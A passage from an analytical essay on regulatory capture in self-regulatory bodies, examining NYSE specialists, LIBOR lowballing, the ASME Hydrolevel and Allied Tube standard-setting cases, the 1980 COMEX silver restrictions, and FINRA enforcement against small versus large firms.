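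A small budget is a less convincing explanation. Four thousand alerts in four years is about four per trading day, and the exchange had revenue of nearly $1.1 billion in 2003. A lack of expertise has more support, since some investigators did not know how the specialist's workstation operated or wrongly believed that analysts had reviewed every alert. But the analysts judged roughly three-quarters of the alerts they reviewed to be likely violations, so they already knew enough to see that the problem was widespread.

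The specialists' influence over the exchange is a plausible explanation. An SEC study had already called in 1963 for floor members to have less control over how exchanges were governed and regulated. The New York exchange did not require all its directors to be independent of its members until after the scandal period, when it also created a chief regulatory officer who reported to the board instead of to management. However, the SEC's order does not give the number of earlier directors who came from specialist firms, and it identifies none who interfered with surveillance or a case.

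The record supports the conclusion that the exchange long tolerated profitable violations by central members, but it doesn't prove that those members arranged this. The SEC found that the exchange "knew or should have known" that its system changes were inadequate, a standard that covers carelessness as well as deliberate protection. The record also lacks a comparison with similar violations by less important firms, which would help establish whether enforcement was selective.

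The exchange eventually acted in June 2002, when it discovered extensive interpositioning by one specialist and began a study of the whole floor, which led to a broader investigation. In 2004 it and the SEC jointly settled with all seven firms, which repaid the customers' losses and paid $90 million in penalties. The SEC censured the exchange the next year but did not fine it, citing the exchange's reforms and its promise to spend $20 million on outside audits.

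Federal prosecutors also brought indictments over an estimated $20 million in illicit gains, as Deseret News' *15 NYSE specialists charged* describes. The SEC (2005) brought civil proceedings against 20 former specialists, including two former chief executives of one specialist firm. In 2009 a decision in an SEC proceeding cleared several specialists of fraud but found that they had broken the exchange's rules. The SEC also sought an order requiring the exchange to discipline those it had not already punished.

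### LIBOR and the banks that supervised themselves

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Payments on mortgages, business loans and financial contracts around the world depended on it. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), the banks' trade association, ran LIBOR.

Each working day, banks on a panel submitted the rates at which they believed they could borrow. The calculation excluded the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest, but a single bank could still move the result.

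Suppose sixteen banks submit rates from 5.00% to 5.15%, each one basis point (0.01 percentage points) above the last. LIBOR is then 5.075%. If the highest bank submits 5.00% instead, LIBOR falls to 5.065%, because the false submission changes which eight rates are averaged. A bank that owed three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion would save about $250,000.

Barclays, one of the largest British banks, made false submissions for two reasons. The Financial Services Authority (FSA, 2012), Britain's financial regulator at the time, found that Barclays traders had asked the employees who submitted rates to adjust them to make the traders' positions more profitable. Then, from September 2007, managers told those employees to submit lower rates because a high rate suggested that other banks did not trust Barclays with their money. This practice became known as lowballing.

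The BBA's Foreign Exchange and Money Markets Committee oversaw the process. In 2008 The Independent's *BBA fights to shore up confidence in Libor system* reported that the committee had 13 members, whose names were secret. Four years later, American Banker's *Libor Committee Clings to Anonymity After Rigging Scandal* reported that the names were still secret and that the committee published no minutes. The BBA said the secrecy was meant to protect members from lobbying, but it also kept outsiders from seeing which banks were judging their own conduct.

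*Hayes trial hears BBA ditched plan to stop Libor 'low-balling'* describes a memo that emerged at the later trial of a trader accused of manipulating LIBOR. In it, a BBA official named Ewan warned that the committee consisted largely of major contributors to LIBOR who were also the association's largest members.

#### What the BBA knew and what it did

The BBA had heard for years that banks skewed their submissions. *BBA and BoE aware of banks submitting false rates* quotes a representative of the bank HBOS who said during one of the BBA's reviews that some companies quoted rates to suit their positions and that "It has always been the way."

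The warnings grew more specific as credit tightened in 2007. That autumn, a BBA official attended a Bank of England meeting where participants discussed LIBOR rates that were below banks' actual borrowing costs, according to Gulf News' *UK regulators may have missed Libor red flags*. On November 29, Ewan wrote in an email that he was getting more and more comments calling the rates "unrealistically low", according to *BBA avoided knowing which banks were rigging Libor, jury hears*. The same day, a Barclays employee planned to submit 5.50% for one-month dollar loans, when market offers stood at 5.60%. His managers overruled him, and Barclays submitted 5.30%.

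In April 2008 a Barclays manager told the FSA, "are we guilty of being part of the pack? You could say we are." Barclays made similar comments to the BBA. A former member of the Thomson Reuters team that worked on LIBOR said the BBA received weekly warnings of distortion in 2008, according to GlobalCapital's *BBA Said Warned Of LIBOR Problem*.

The BBA's only penalties were a reprimand and removal from the panel, and it never removed a bank. In spring 2008 its officials proposed removing banks that could not support their submissions with evidence. Ewan had already noted in his memo that the large banks on the committee might not approve. After committee members received the recommendations in April, Miles Storey, a senior manager at Barclays, telephoned Ewan. The BBA later dropped the plan. The sequence suggests, but does not prove, that the call caused the reversal.

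The BBA wrote to Barclays in April and May 2008 that lowballing, if it was happening, was unacceptable, and it announced a review. The governor of the Bank of England wrote on May 31 that the review "seems wholly inadequate", and the head of the New York Federal Reserve sent him a list of recommendations the next day, according to the Bank of England's *Timeline of communications about BBA Libor review in 2008*.

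In June the BBA asked for comments on its proposals. The manager who wrote Barclays' response did not mention that he had told employees to lower their submissions. In August the BBA accepted the contributing banks' own assurances, announcing that all of them were confident in their submissions and that the committee would keep the existing process.

Barclays began lowering its submissions again in September, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Late that year the BBA added two sub-committees and a three-step disciplinary procedure, as MPA's *LIBOR gets enhanced governance and scrutiny procedures* reported. The BBA also gave committee places to two more banks that did not contribute to LIBOR, one American and one European, according to The Independent's *BBA revises Libor procedure*. In 2009 the BBA required contributors to audit their procedures. Barclays signed the new terms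 but at first changed nothing.

#### What outside investigators found

Barclays settled in June 2012. Jones (2012) reported in *‘Done…for you big boy’* that it paid £59.5 million to the FSA, the largest fine in that agency's history, and about £230 million in American penalties. The FSA found that Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009. When it asked three managers who was responsible for controls on the desk that made the submissions, it got three different answers. The Swiss bank UBS settled with the FSA in December 2012.

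The British government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior FSA official, to review LIBOR. The Wheatley Review found that neither submitting rates nor administering the benchmark was a regulated activity under British law. Its key recommendation was to regulate both, according to the FSA's *Annual Report 2012/13*. The BBA had said in March 2012 that it had no plans to give up oversight, but it reconsidered after the Barclays fine, Markets Media reported.

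The rival explanations deserve more weight here than at the New York exchange. Banks had nearly stopped making each other loans of more than a day, so there were few real transactions to compare with a submission. The FSA's *Internal Audit report* (2013) concluded that these conditions would have caused LIBOR to diverge from other market rates even if nobody had cheated. The FSA, the government's regulator, also missed the problem. The report found 74 sets of communications that referred to lowballing or could have suggested it, including 26 that referred to it directly, and faulted the FSA for not being more inquisitive. Since an agency that the banks did not govern made a similar mistake, the BBA's slowness alone is weak evidence of capture.

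But the decision to drop the plan is harder to explain innocently. The plan needed no new technology and required the banks to produce the evidence, so cost was not an obvious obstacle. The committee's bankers had as much expertise as anyone. The BBA's own official had predicted that the association's largest members might oppose enforcement because it would affect them. Of these cases, LIBOR is the strongest evidence of capture by large members, although outsiders cannot tell which banks opposed the plan or what reasons they gave without the committee's minutes.

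Barclays' behavior also complicates the idea that large members will police one another. It believed its competitors' submissions were too low and complained about them to the BBA and regulators, but it was less frank about its own. In this it resembled the large firm in the earlier example, which wanted strict enforcement for everyone else.

### An important customer at Nasdaq

In 2002 the NASD owned both the Nasdaq stock market and NASD Regulation, the subsidiary that policed it. Nasdaq paid its regulator $76.7 million for its services that year and $61.8 million in 2003. Despite this financial relationship, the SEC (2005) found that the trouble began with Nasdaq employees who did not pass on what they knew.

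The case involved MarketXT, an electronic trading firm. Nasdaq earned fees for reporting trades in stocks listed on other exchanges and shared the money with firms that reported enough of these trades. The rebate on some trades could exceed what Nasdaq charged for them. MarketXT therefore wrote a program that rapidly bought and sold the same securities solely to collect rebates. On March 22, 2002, a Nasdaq employee confirmed to someone at MarketXT that the firm needed 18,000 more trades to qualify. MarketXT reported enough trades to qualify over the next three business days.

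A Nasdaq analyst noticed that the same broker seemed to be on both sides of the trades. MarketXT attributed the trades to unrelated day traders, but a Nasdaq supervisor found this explanation implausible. Nobody referred the matter to NASD Regulation, whose automated surveillance also failed to detect it.

MarketXT had meanwhile fallen more than $2 million behind on its bills, counting its affiliates' debts. This was a sign that it might have less than the minimum capital brokers must hold, and it did. A senior Nasdaq official intervened to keep its service running. According to a June 2002 email, the firm was "an important customer" because it supplied the most liquidity, or ready offers to trade, on one of Nasdaq's systems. Nasdaq did not tell NASD Regulation about the unpaid bills. NASD Regulation had received its own automated warning about the firm's finances but did not complete the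 usual inquiry.

There is good evidence of commercial influence in the case of the unpaid bills, because the reason is stated in the email. The evidence is weaker for the suspicious trades. The SEC listed several possible explanations, including untrained staff, no system for tracking referrals, and a mistaken belief that NASD Regulation was already investigating. It thought Nasdaq's desire for market share might also have contributed. But Nasdaq staff referred three other problems involving MarketXT that year, which they probably would not have done if the firm had been protected.

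NASD Regulation also brought a case against another firm for similar trades in June 2002, so it was willing to punish the practice when it knew about it. The record supports poor training and communication as the main reasons for the missed referral, and commercial favoritism as the reason Nasdaq kept serving a customer that could not pay its bills. It does not show that Nasdaq's payments bought leniency from NASD Regulation. MarketXT closed its securities business that July, so its importance did not protect it for long.

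## How rules and certificates are used against rivals

A large member can benefit at any time from influence over the rules, but it benefits from lax enforcement only when it has broken one. A rule that disqualifies a competitor's product drives away customers without anyone having to accuse the competitor of a violation. The large member may influence how the body interprets a rule, how members vote on a new one, or what the board does in an emergency.

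Two of the best-documented examples come from organizations that write technical standards. These organizations have power because governments copy their standards into law, and because inspectors, insurers and customers avoid products that don't meet them. They are not SROs in the full sense, since they don't discipline manufacturers.

### A question about boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit that had over 90,000 members in the early 1980s. Its boiler code was advisory, but 46 states and all but one Canadian province had adopted it. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court described how two men used one paragraph of the code against a newcomer.

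A boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. The code therefore required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, the tube that shows the water level. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Its version used a float that sank with the water and tripped a switch.

In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a different design, a fixed probe in the side of the boiler. Because boiling water surges and bubbles, the probe could briefly lose contact with it even when the boiler had enough water. Hydrolevel added a short time delay to keep these interruptions from shutting off the fuel.

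Early in 1971 the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, an M&M customer for several years, switched to Hydrolevel. An M&M vice president, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for an insurance company controlled by the conglomerate ITT, which bought M&M within the year.

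They agreed that M&M would ask ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter, wording it to get a negative answer, and another M&M vice president signed it. ASME's committee secretary, a full-time employee, W. Bradford Hoyt, forwarded it to Hardin, as was routine. As chairman, Hardin could answer without consulting his subcommittee if he treated the answer as "unofficial", and he did so. Hoyt signed Hardin's text without checking its accuracy and mailed it on ASME stationery on April 29, 1971.

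According to the reply, a cutoff should work "immediately and positively" at the lowest visible water level, and a delay would leave no assurance against the water falling dangerously low. The federal appeals court that later heard the case pointed out that the conclusion about delay doesn't follow. If the water drops an inch a minute, it falls half an inch during a 30-second delay. A probe mounted an inch above the lowest visible level would then stop the fuel with half an inch to spare.

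M&M instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code. Hydrolevel learned of the reply months later from a former customer, and in March 1972 it demanded a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee, which voted to confirm the part of the reply about immediate operation. In June the full committee wrote that there was "no intent" in the code to prohibit time delays. But the letter also confirmed the intent of the original reply and ended with a warning, suggested by James, about delays. It would hardly have reassured a cautious buyer, and Hydrolevel continued to have trouble selling its device.

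ASME investigated in 1974, after the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about Hydrolevel's difficulties. It concluded that all its officials had acted properly, because it never discovered that James had worked on the original letter. His role became public in March 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

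ASME's procedure failed because it let one person answer in the society's name without anyone checking the answer, so Hardin could answer a question he had helped to write. Having an industry executive on the subcommittee was not improper in itself. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), an article from the American Society of Civil Engineers, calls such participation ethical and valuable when the committee balances the interested parties and everyone discloses their interests.

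The lawsuit also produced direct evidence that M&M intended to steer the body's decisions repeatedly, which critics can rarely prove about a firm. In a memo of November 1973, an M&M executive recommended keeping James because he was good at persuading the committees that wrote codes to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it for M&M's market share of more than 70%. The memo is weaker evidence that the strategy worked, because the executive was arguing for keeping James and may have exaggerated his usefulness, and M&M may have owed its share mostly to good products.

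### Who should pay when members misuse a society's name

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A firm that wins a private antitrust suit collects three times its losses. M&M settled with Hydrolevel for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost, and the court entered a judgment of more than $7 million, over half of the yearly budget that the Supreme Court later reported for the society. The appeals court upheld liability but ruled that the damages were excessive and ordered them recalculated.

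The U.S. Supreme Court rejected ASME's argument that it should be liable only if it had approved the scheme or the men had meant to benefit the society. The Court applied the doctrine of apparent authority, under which an organization is liable for what its agents do with authority it appears to have given them. Customers believed the letter because it came from ASME, regardless of Hardin's motive. The Court also thought that ASME's proposed rule would encourage societies to supervise their committees as little as possible, because a society that didn't know about a scheme could not have approved it.

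Only five justices accepted this reasoning. Chief Justice Burger agreed that ASME should lose, but on the narrower ground that the jury had found ASME had ratified the men's conduct. The three dissenters, led by Justice Powell, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone and faced a crippling penalty for one fraudulent answer. They thought ASME might stop answering inquiries to protect itself, which would help neither competition nor safety.

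Powell was right that the result looked unfair, since the company that benefited from the scheme paid about a tenth as much as the original judgment against ASME. But only ASME could change the procedure that made the scheme possible, and the threat of liability seems to have pushed it to do so. In response to the lawsuit, ASME began publishing the inquiries it received and its replies. The reviews this required turned up a few technical errors, which ASME corrected in print.

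The Court left open the question of a good-faith interpretation of a code "reasonably supported by health or safety considerations", which it said it was not dealing with. A large member that had acted mainly to keep out a competitor could therefore still hope to avoid liability if the hazard was real.

### Packing a meeting about electrical conduit

The makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires inside a building, could point to such a hazard. Carlon, a division of Indian Head, made conduit from PVC plastic, which it said was more pliable than steel, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. But PVC can give off toxic smoke in a fire, and both sides accepted that concern about this had an objective basis.

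Carlon needed the approval of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body with more than 31,500 members that revises the National Electrical Code every three years. By 1982, 45 of the 51 jurisdictions surveyed (the states and the District of Columbia) had adopted the code, 26 of them without changes. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit recounted this history in *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987).

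A panel of technical experts considered each proposal first, and no single interest could hold more than a third of its seats. The panel rejected Carlon's proposal at first, then approved it in December 1979 after more fact-finding and field demonstrations. But a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting, in Boston in May 1980, could send it back. The meeting had no limit on any one interest's share of the votes, and anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

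Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to bring as many voters as possible. It recruited 155, including employees, sales agents and the wife of its national sales director, and paid more than $100,000 for their memberships and expenses, or about $650 a vote. The steel companies brought 230 voters in all.

At the meeting, Allied's recruits sat according to a seating chart, and group leaders with walkie-talkies told them how to vote. Few had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke against the proposal. The motion to send the proposal back passed by 394 votes to 390. It would have failed if five of the recruits who voted for it had stayed at home.

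Carlon had lobbied too, asking for support from the plastics industry, fire marshals and the NFPA's health care section. It hadn't recruited new members, partly because the man running its campaign believed until about April 18 that the rules did not allow such a motion. By then it was too late for new members to qualify to vote. If Carlon had been better prepared, it might have packed the meeting with its own people, but then the code would have depended on which industry could bring more voters.

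The NFPA's board denied Carlon's appeal, finding that Allied had circumvented the rules without violating them. Carlon sued, and a jury found that Allied had "subverted" the process and cost Carlon $3.8 million in profits, or $11.4 million after tripling. The trial judge set the verdict aside because he thought Allied was immune.

### Why Allied had no immunity

The claim of immunity was based on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about railroads that had campaigned for laws to hamper competing truckers. The Court held that antitrust law does not apply to companies' efforts to persuade the government to pass a law, even when their aim is to hurt a rival. This is known as the *Noerr* doctrine. The judge in Carlon's case reasoned that because so many states copied the electrical code, lobbying the NFPA amounted to lobbying the states.

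The appeals court reinstated the verdict, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that decision 7–2 in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Both courts emphasized that the NFPA was a private association whose members, unlike legislators, did not answer to the public, and that some of them had business reasons to restrict competition. Allied could also have taken its concerns about PVC directly to state and city governments, over half of which had amended the code or declined to adopt it, according to Allied's own survey.

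The U.S. Supreme Court also held that Allied's compliance with the NFPA's rules was not a sufficient defense. The Court reasoned that partisanship is normal in politics, but a private standard can be expected to help competition only if the body that sets it has safeguards against bias by members with a financial stake. An association cannot make its members' anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules that lack those safeguards. After the vote, the NFPA changed its rules to prevent a repeat.

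The ruling denies immunity at least to a company that has an interest in a standard and takes part in setting it, but only for the damage that the standard itself does in the marketplace. Carlon's award covered sales it lost because the exclusion gave its product a bad name. Carlon did not seek compensation for governments' adoption of the code, although a state ban can do far more damage than customers' doubts. Later in 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court returned a similar dispute, *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc.*, to a lower court to reconsider in light of this ruling.

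Carlon could prove its case because packing the meeting was conspicuous, involving planning sessions, travel expenses and hundreds of witnesses. Allied also admitted that it had a commercial interest in the result and had agreed with the other steel companies to oppose the proposal. A violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. If a large company acted alone and gave the technical panel a slanted but plausible study, a competitor would have much less evidence to show a jury.

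### The silver restrictions of January 1980

The engineers and the fire association had years to improve their procedures, but an exchange in an emergency may have only a few hours, and its board members may already stand to gain or lose money on the outcome. COMEX, the New York exchange for trading metals contracts, faced this problem in January 1980.

A silver futures contract is a promise to buy or sell a fixed amount of silver at a set price on a later date. The buyer is "long" and profits if the price rises, and the seller is "short" and profits if it falls. Most traders cancel their contracts before the date by making the opposite trade, but a long can insist on receiving the metal. In a squeeze, a few longs control most of the silver available for delivery, so the shorts can't get enough elsewhere and may have to pay almost any price to get out of their contracts.

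The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the oil heirs Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, with six other defendants, allegedly acquired more than 100 million ounces of silver. The price rose from less than $11 an ounce in September 1979 to a record $50 in mid-January 1980.

On January 7 the COMEX board adopted Silver Rule 7, which limited the number of contracts a trader could hold. *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, a university timeline of the crisis, gives the limit as 500 contracts a month and says the exchange aimed the rule at the Hunts and did not intend it to affect commercial firms. On January 21 the board restricted silver trading to liquidation, which meant traders could close existing contracts but not open new ones.

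Under the liquidation rule, a long could sell only to a short who wanted to get out. The shorts knew he had no other buyers, so they could offer him less. A long with plenty of cash could wait and demand delivery of his silver, but one who had borrowed heavily could not hold out once the price began to fall. Silver soon dropped to around $35 an ounce, and by the end of March it was below $11.

#### What the board members stood to gain

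Falling prices helped anyone who was short, and several claims were made that COMEX's board members were. Reason's *The Silver Trading Caper* quotes Phillip Bloom, a lawyer for a group of longs considering a suit against the exchange. He said many people on the board were "known to have been short hedgers", meaning they had sold futures to protect the value of metal they owned. Herbert Hunt, who like Bloom was speaking for the losing side, suggested in The New American that some board members had a vested interest in forcing prices down.

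The only specific figure comes from a blog post, Slope of Hope's *Destruction of a Billionaire*, which puts the combined short position of 23 board members at 38 million ounces. A position that size would have lost $38 million for each one-dollar rise in the silver price, and nearly $1.5 billion as the price rose from $11 to $50. The figure is unverified, and the calculation ignores any silver the members owned, which would have risen in value.

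Even a fully protected dealer had reason to want the rally stopped. Suppose he owned a million ounces of silver and had sold futures on the same amount. When the price rose from $20 to $50 an ounce, he lost $30 million on the futures and gained $30 million on the metal. He had to cover the futures losses immediately in cash, a demand known as a margin call, but he couldn't collect his gain without selling the metal. Reason reports that metals dealers were facing huge margin calls and that their banks had become increasingly unwilling to lend them the money. A board member in this position could vote for the restriction to save his business without having bet on the price.

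#### The case for the restriction

The exchange also had good reasons to act. In mid-December, contracts for silver in the first months of 1980 were already 3.4 times the free stocks, according to *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*. ThinkAdvisor's *The Silver Crisis* (2009) recounts that the federal commissioners who oversaw futures trading were divided and did nothing. The exchanges demanded larger deposits from traders, which hardly slowed the Hunts while prices were rising. When the exchanges limited positions, the Hunts traded through several accounts under different names.

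The Hunts said in 1985 that their conduct had been "totally above board", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*. In 1989 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal futures regulator, said their buying had broken its rules against manipulation and driven silver to artificially high prices.

Bache, a brokerage firm that held accounts for the Hunts, later asked the board not to open the silver market on March 27, according to an SEC staff report. Silver traded that day anyway and closed at $10.80. Both an impartial board and a board full of shorts would have had reason to let trading go on, since closing the market would have interrupted a fall in prices that benefited the shorts. The episode therefore doesn't show that the board could resist a powerful firm.

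The January restriction is just as hard to interpret, since either kind of board might have adopted it. I think the exchange probably did need to do something drastic, but that doesn't show that its directors were impartial. Records of each director's market position on the day of the vote, and of who spoke for which measure, would be much better evidence than the shorts' later profits. The episode is evidence of how much power an emergency gives a board whose members may have a stake in the result. It isn't a case of large members crushing a small rival, because the Hunts were also among the largest traders in the market.

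### Judging a safety reason from outside

Boilers can explode, burning PVC releases toxic gas, and a market squeeze can ruin firms that have done nothing wrong. An outsider usually needs test results or trading records to judge whether such a danger justifies a particular rule, but the industry's firms hold most of this evidence. The experts who could interpret it often work for those firms too.

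Courts have the same problem. Allied argued that judges lack technical expertise, and that companies will stop producing costly safety information if they fear triple damages for taking part in standard-setting. The second argument has some merit, because the firms with the most at stake are also the most likely to pay for safety research. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit nevertheless declined to weigh the science and condemned the way Allied had won the vote. It held that the "objective validity" of a restraint is no defense, just as a reasonable price is no defense for companies that fix prices.

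A court that judges the procedure doesn't have to decide what level of toxicity is acceptable. But a company can then lose even if its safety concern is correct, and the court may uphold a biased rule if its supporters followed a respectable procedure.

Outsiders can learn more by checking whether the rule is broader than the danger requires. Hardin's reply cast doubt on every time delay, although the danger depended on where the device was mounted, and ASME's committee later admitted that the code did not prohibit delays. Allied particularly stressed fires in high-rise buildings, but the vote kept PVC conduit out of the 1981 code for buildings of every height. The 1984 edition allowed it in buildings of less than three stories. COMEX does better on this test because the exchanges had tried milder measures before they stopped new purchases.

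This check still requires technical knowledge, and it takes time that a small company may not have. Carlon waited eight years from the vote in Boston to the Supreme Court's decision. Hydrolevel waited eleven years from Hardin's letter to its own Supreme Court decision, and had sold its business long before then.

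## Whether small firms are punished more than large ones

Hydrolevel and Carlon could eventually show a court who had worked against them and how. Small brokerage firms that suspect FINRA of favoring their larger rivals rarely have such evidence, so they argue from statistics. These are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many violations firms of each size commit. An SRO knows only about violations that its examiners find or others report. Firms also differ in what they sell, who their customers are, and how many lawyers and compliance staff they can afford.

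Suppose a large firm has 10,000 brokers and faces 20 disciplinary cases in a year, or 2 per 1,000 brokers. A group of small firms with 1,000 brokers in total faces 10 cases, or 10 per 1,000, which is five times the large firm's rate. The table shows what these rates could mean if the large firm's brokers commit 20 violations per 1,000, or 200 in all.

| True violations per 1,000 brokers at small firms | Share of the large firm's violations that lead to a case | Share of the small firms' violations that lead to a case |
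|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 25% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 10% | 5% |

If brokers at small firms break the rules twice as often as those at large firms, the SRO pursues small firms' violations much more readily. If they do so five times as often, it treats both groups alike, and if they do so ten times as often, it is lenient toward small firms. The five-to-one gap in cases therefore proves bias only if the violation rates are known to be closer than that. Even then, small firms' violations might be more serious, or easier to find because a ten-person firm has fewer books to read.

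Counting cases is also a problem because one case against a large firm may cover thousands of trades over several years, while the same misconduct at twenty small firms might produce twenty cases.

### Estimating the true violation rate

Customer complaints are the most plentiful source. Investors sent 11,908 directly to FINRA in 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*. Suppose customers in the example made 200 complaints about the large firm and 60 about the small ones. The SRO would then have brought one case for every ten complaints about the large firm and one for every six about the small firms. The gap would shrink from 5:1 to about 1.7:1.

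But complaints don't reliably indicate violations. Customers complain about losses that involved no misconduct, and they miss thefts as small as the few cents a share that specialists took at the New York Stock Exchange. Complaints to FINRA rose from 5,472 in 2020 to 14,311 in 2021, but misconduct surely didn't increase that much in a year.

Arbitration awards are better evidence because arbitrators have heard both sides. But a claim ends in an award only if the customer pursues it to the end and the firm doesn't settle. A large firm that quietly settles with its angriest customers will therefore have a cleaner record than a small firm that fights and loses.

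Later findings by other regulators are probably the most useful evidence, because the SRO's members don't control them. Researchers could take violations that state regulators found and the SRO had already examined, then compare how often the SRO had acted on them at small and large firms. If it had acted on 60% of those at small firms but only 20% at large ones, that would be a strong reason to suspect favoritism, unless the state regulators had been selective about which firms they examined.

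A sudden change in enforcement can also help distinguish stricter enforcement from worse conduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Assessing the SEC's Role As Enforcer Against Financial Misconduct* describes a model in which managers know what they gain from misconduct but the SEC does not. The researchers evaluated it using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after which the SEC seems to have pursued large firms harder. When cases jump soon after a new law, enforcement is a more likely cause than a sudden change in firms' honesty. But firms also adjust their behavior once they expect stricter enforcement, so the two effects soon become hard to separate.

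### FINRA's cases by firm size

The newest figures by firm size come from a law firm, CSG Law. It counted 103 formal FINRA actions against small firms (up to 150 brokers) in 2025, 27% more than in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). Over the same year, actions against large firms (at least 500 brokers) fell by more than 30%, and FINRA's total fell by about 23%.

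CSG Law also found that actions against small firms had risen four years in a row and were up more than 90% since 2020, while those against large firms had fallen by about 32%. A FINRA spokesperson replied that there "most certainly has not been a 90% increase" and that FINRA's own analysis showed a much smaller one, but the quoted reply gave no figure. FINRA's *Key Statistics* doesn't divide cases by firm size, so outsiders can't easily settle the dispute.

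Both sides may have counted honestly. FINRA reports 730 new disciplinary actions for 2024, including minor rule violations and matters it resolved for stock exchanges. Another law firm, Eversheds Sutherland, counted 552, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026), and the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Enforcement data for calendar 2024* gives 544. Trends could differ just as much depending on which actions each side counts.

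Growth in the number of small-firm brokers can't explain an increase. FINRA (2026) reports that their number fell by 7% between 2021 and 2025, to 60,329, while the number at large firms rose by 6%, to 540,984.

The 103 actions against small firms amount to 1.7 per 1,000 brokers. Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA actions of all kinds in 2025. Even if the other 328 had all been against large firms, the large firms' rate would have been 0.6 per 1,000. By this rough comparison, small firms faced at least 2.8 times as many actions per broker, assuming the two law firms' counts are comparable.

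A typical small firm is probably less likely than a large one to face a FINRA case in a given year, even though FINRA charges small firms more often for their size. FINRA has more than 2,900 small members and about 150 large ones, and it brought about 3.6 actions for every 100 small firms. Five or six actions against large firms would have matched that rate, and FINRA probably brought more than that.

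InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) put the previous year's fines at $75 million, of which one company, Robinhood, paid $26 million. A single large case can change the total by about a third, so yearly comparisons of fines by firm size are unreliable.

### Small firms' complaints and FINRA's reply

Small-firm executives have told InvestmentNews for years that FINRA targets them because they lack the money or influence to fight back. They also think FINRA needs to bring a certain number of cases each year to look efficient. Lisa Colone of CSG Law, a former chief counsel of FINRA's enforcement department, said there could be legitimate reasons for the increase in cases, but that the figures strengthen small firms' belief that FINRA treats them more harshly.

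FINRA says in its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* that it sets no minimum target for fines, assumes in its budget that it will collect none, and doesn't base pay on them. This is a good answer to the claim that FINRA fines firms to raise money, but not to the claim that its staff want to bring many cases. Cook, its chief executive, came closer to addressing the second claim in his response to Eckert and Paredes. He promised that a new enforcement manual would tell staff to seek the right outcome in each matter instead of thinking about case numbers or total fines. Eckert and Paredes did not analyze FINRA's past cases, so their review can't show whether firm size affected those cases.

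FINRA's stated priorities could also explain part of the gap. It favors cases that involve repeat violations or harm to customers, especially older customers. If those violations are more common at small firms, even staff who apply the priorities fairly will charge small firms more often.

In 2010 Lisa Roth, the head of a small brokerage, objected that large firms' fines were proportionately small while small firms' were "exorbitant compared to their ability to pay" (InvestmentNews, *Finra board candidates from small B-Ds air big gripe about regulator*, 2010). The average fine rose from $48,500 in 2008 to $278,500 in 2016 (InvestmentNews, *Finra*, 2017). These averages are dated, and a few very large fines against large firms could have produced most of the increase.

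Roth's complaint can be true even without favoritism. A $50,000 fine is 2.5% of revenue for a firm that earns $2 million a year, and a negligible share for one that earns $4 billion. Joel Blumenschein, another small-firm executive, blamed rules that were "the same for everybody". Fines that rose with revenue would hurt firms more equally, but a small firm might then pay little for doing a lot of damage.

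### Why FINRA bars brokers

FINRA's most severe penalty for an individual is a bar from the industry. Tierney, in *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars* (2024), examined FINRA's list of people barred between 1999 and 2023. He excluded 2,869 of the 8,833 entries because they gave only a name and a license number. He searched the public descriptions of the others for words and rule numbers that indicated the reason for the bar.

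Almost four-fifths of the bars involved an allegation that the broker had not complied with FINRA's requests for information. FINRA can't issue subpoenas, so it relies on the threat of exclusion to get answers. If a broker ignores a request for 21 days after receiving notice, FINRA can suspend him in an expedited proceeding. If he does nothing for three months, he is barred automatically. The SEC can reduce an ordinary disciplinary sanction if it is excessive, but it doesn't apply that test to a bar from an expedited proceeding. Most of the remaining bars followed serious misconduct such as fraud or misappropriation.

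Tierney sorted the bars by reason, not by firm size, so his findings are not evidence that FINRA treats small firms' brokers more harshly. They show why a simple count by firm size could mislead. A broker whose employer pays for a lawyer is probably more likely to answer FINRA's letters than one who has lost his job and has no lawyer, even if both broke the same rule. When FINRA bars someone for not answering, it may also never establish what he did, so the bar is little evidence of how often brokers break the underlying rules.

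The missing entries could matter too. Tierney found an average of about 150 bars a year since 2020 and suspected this was too low. FINRA's own figures for 2020 to 2023 are higher, ranging from 178 to 269 a year.

### How the SEC treats large and small firms

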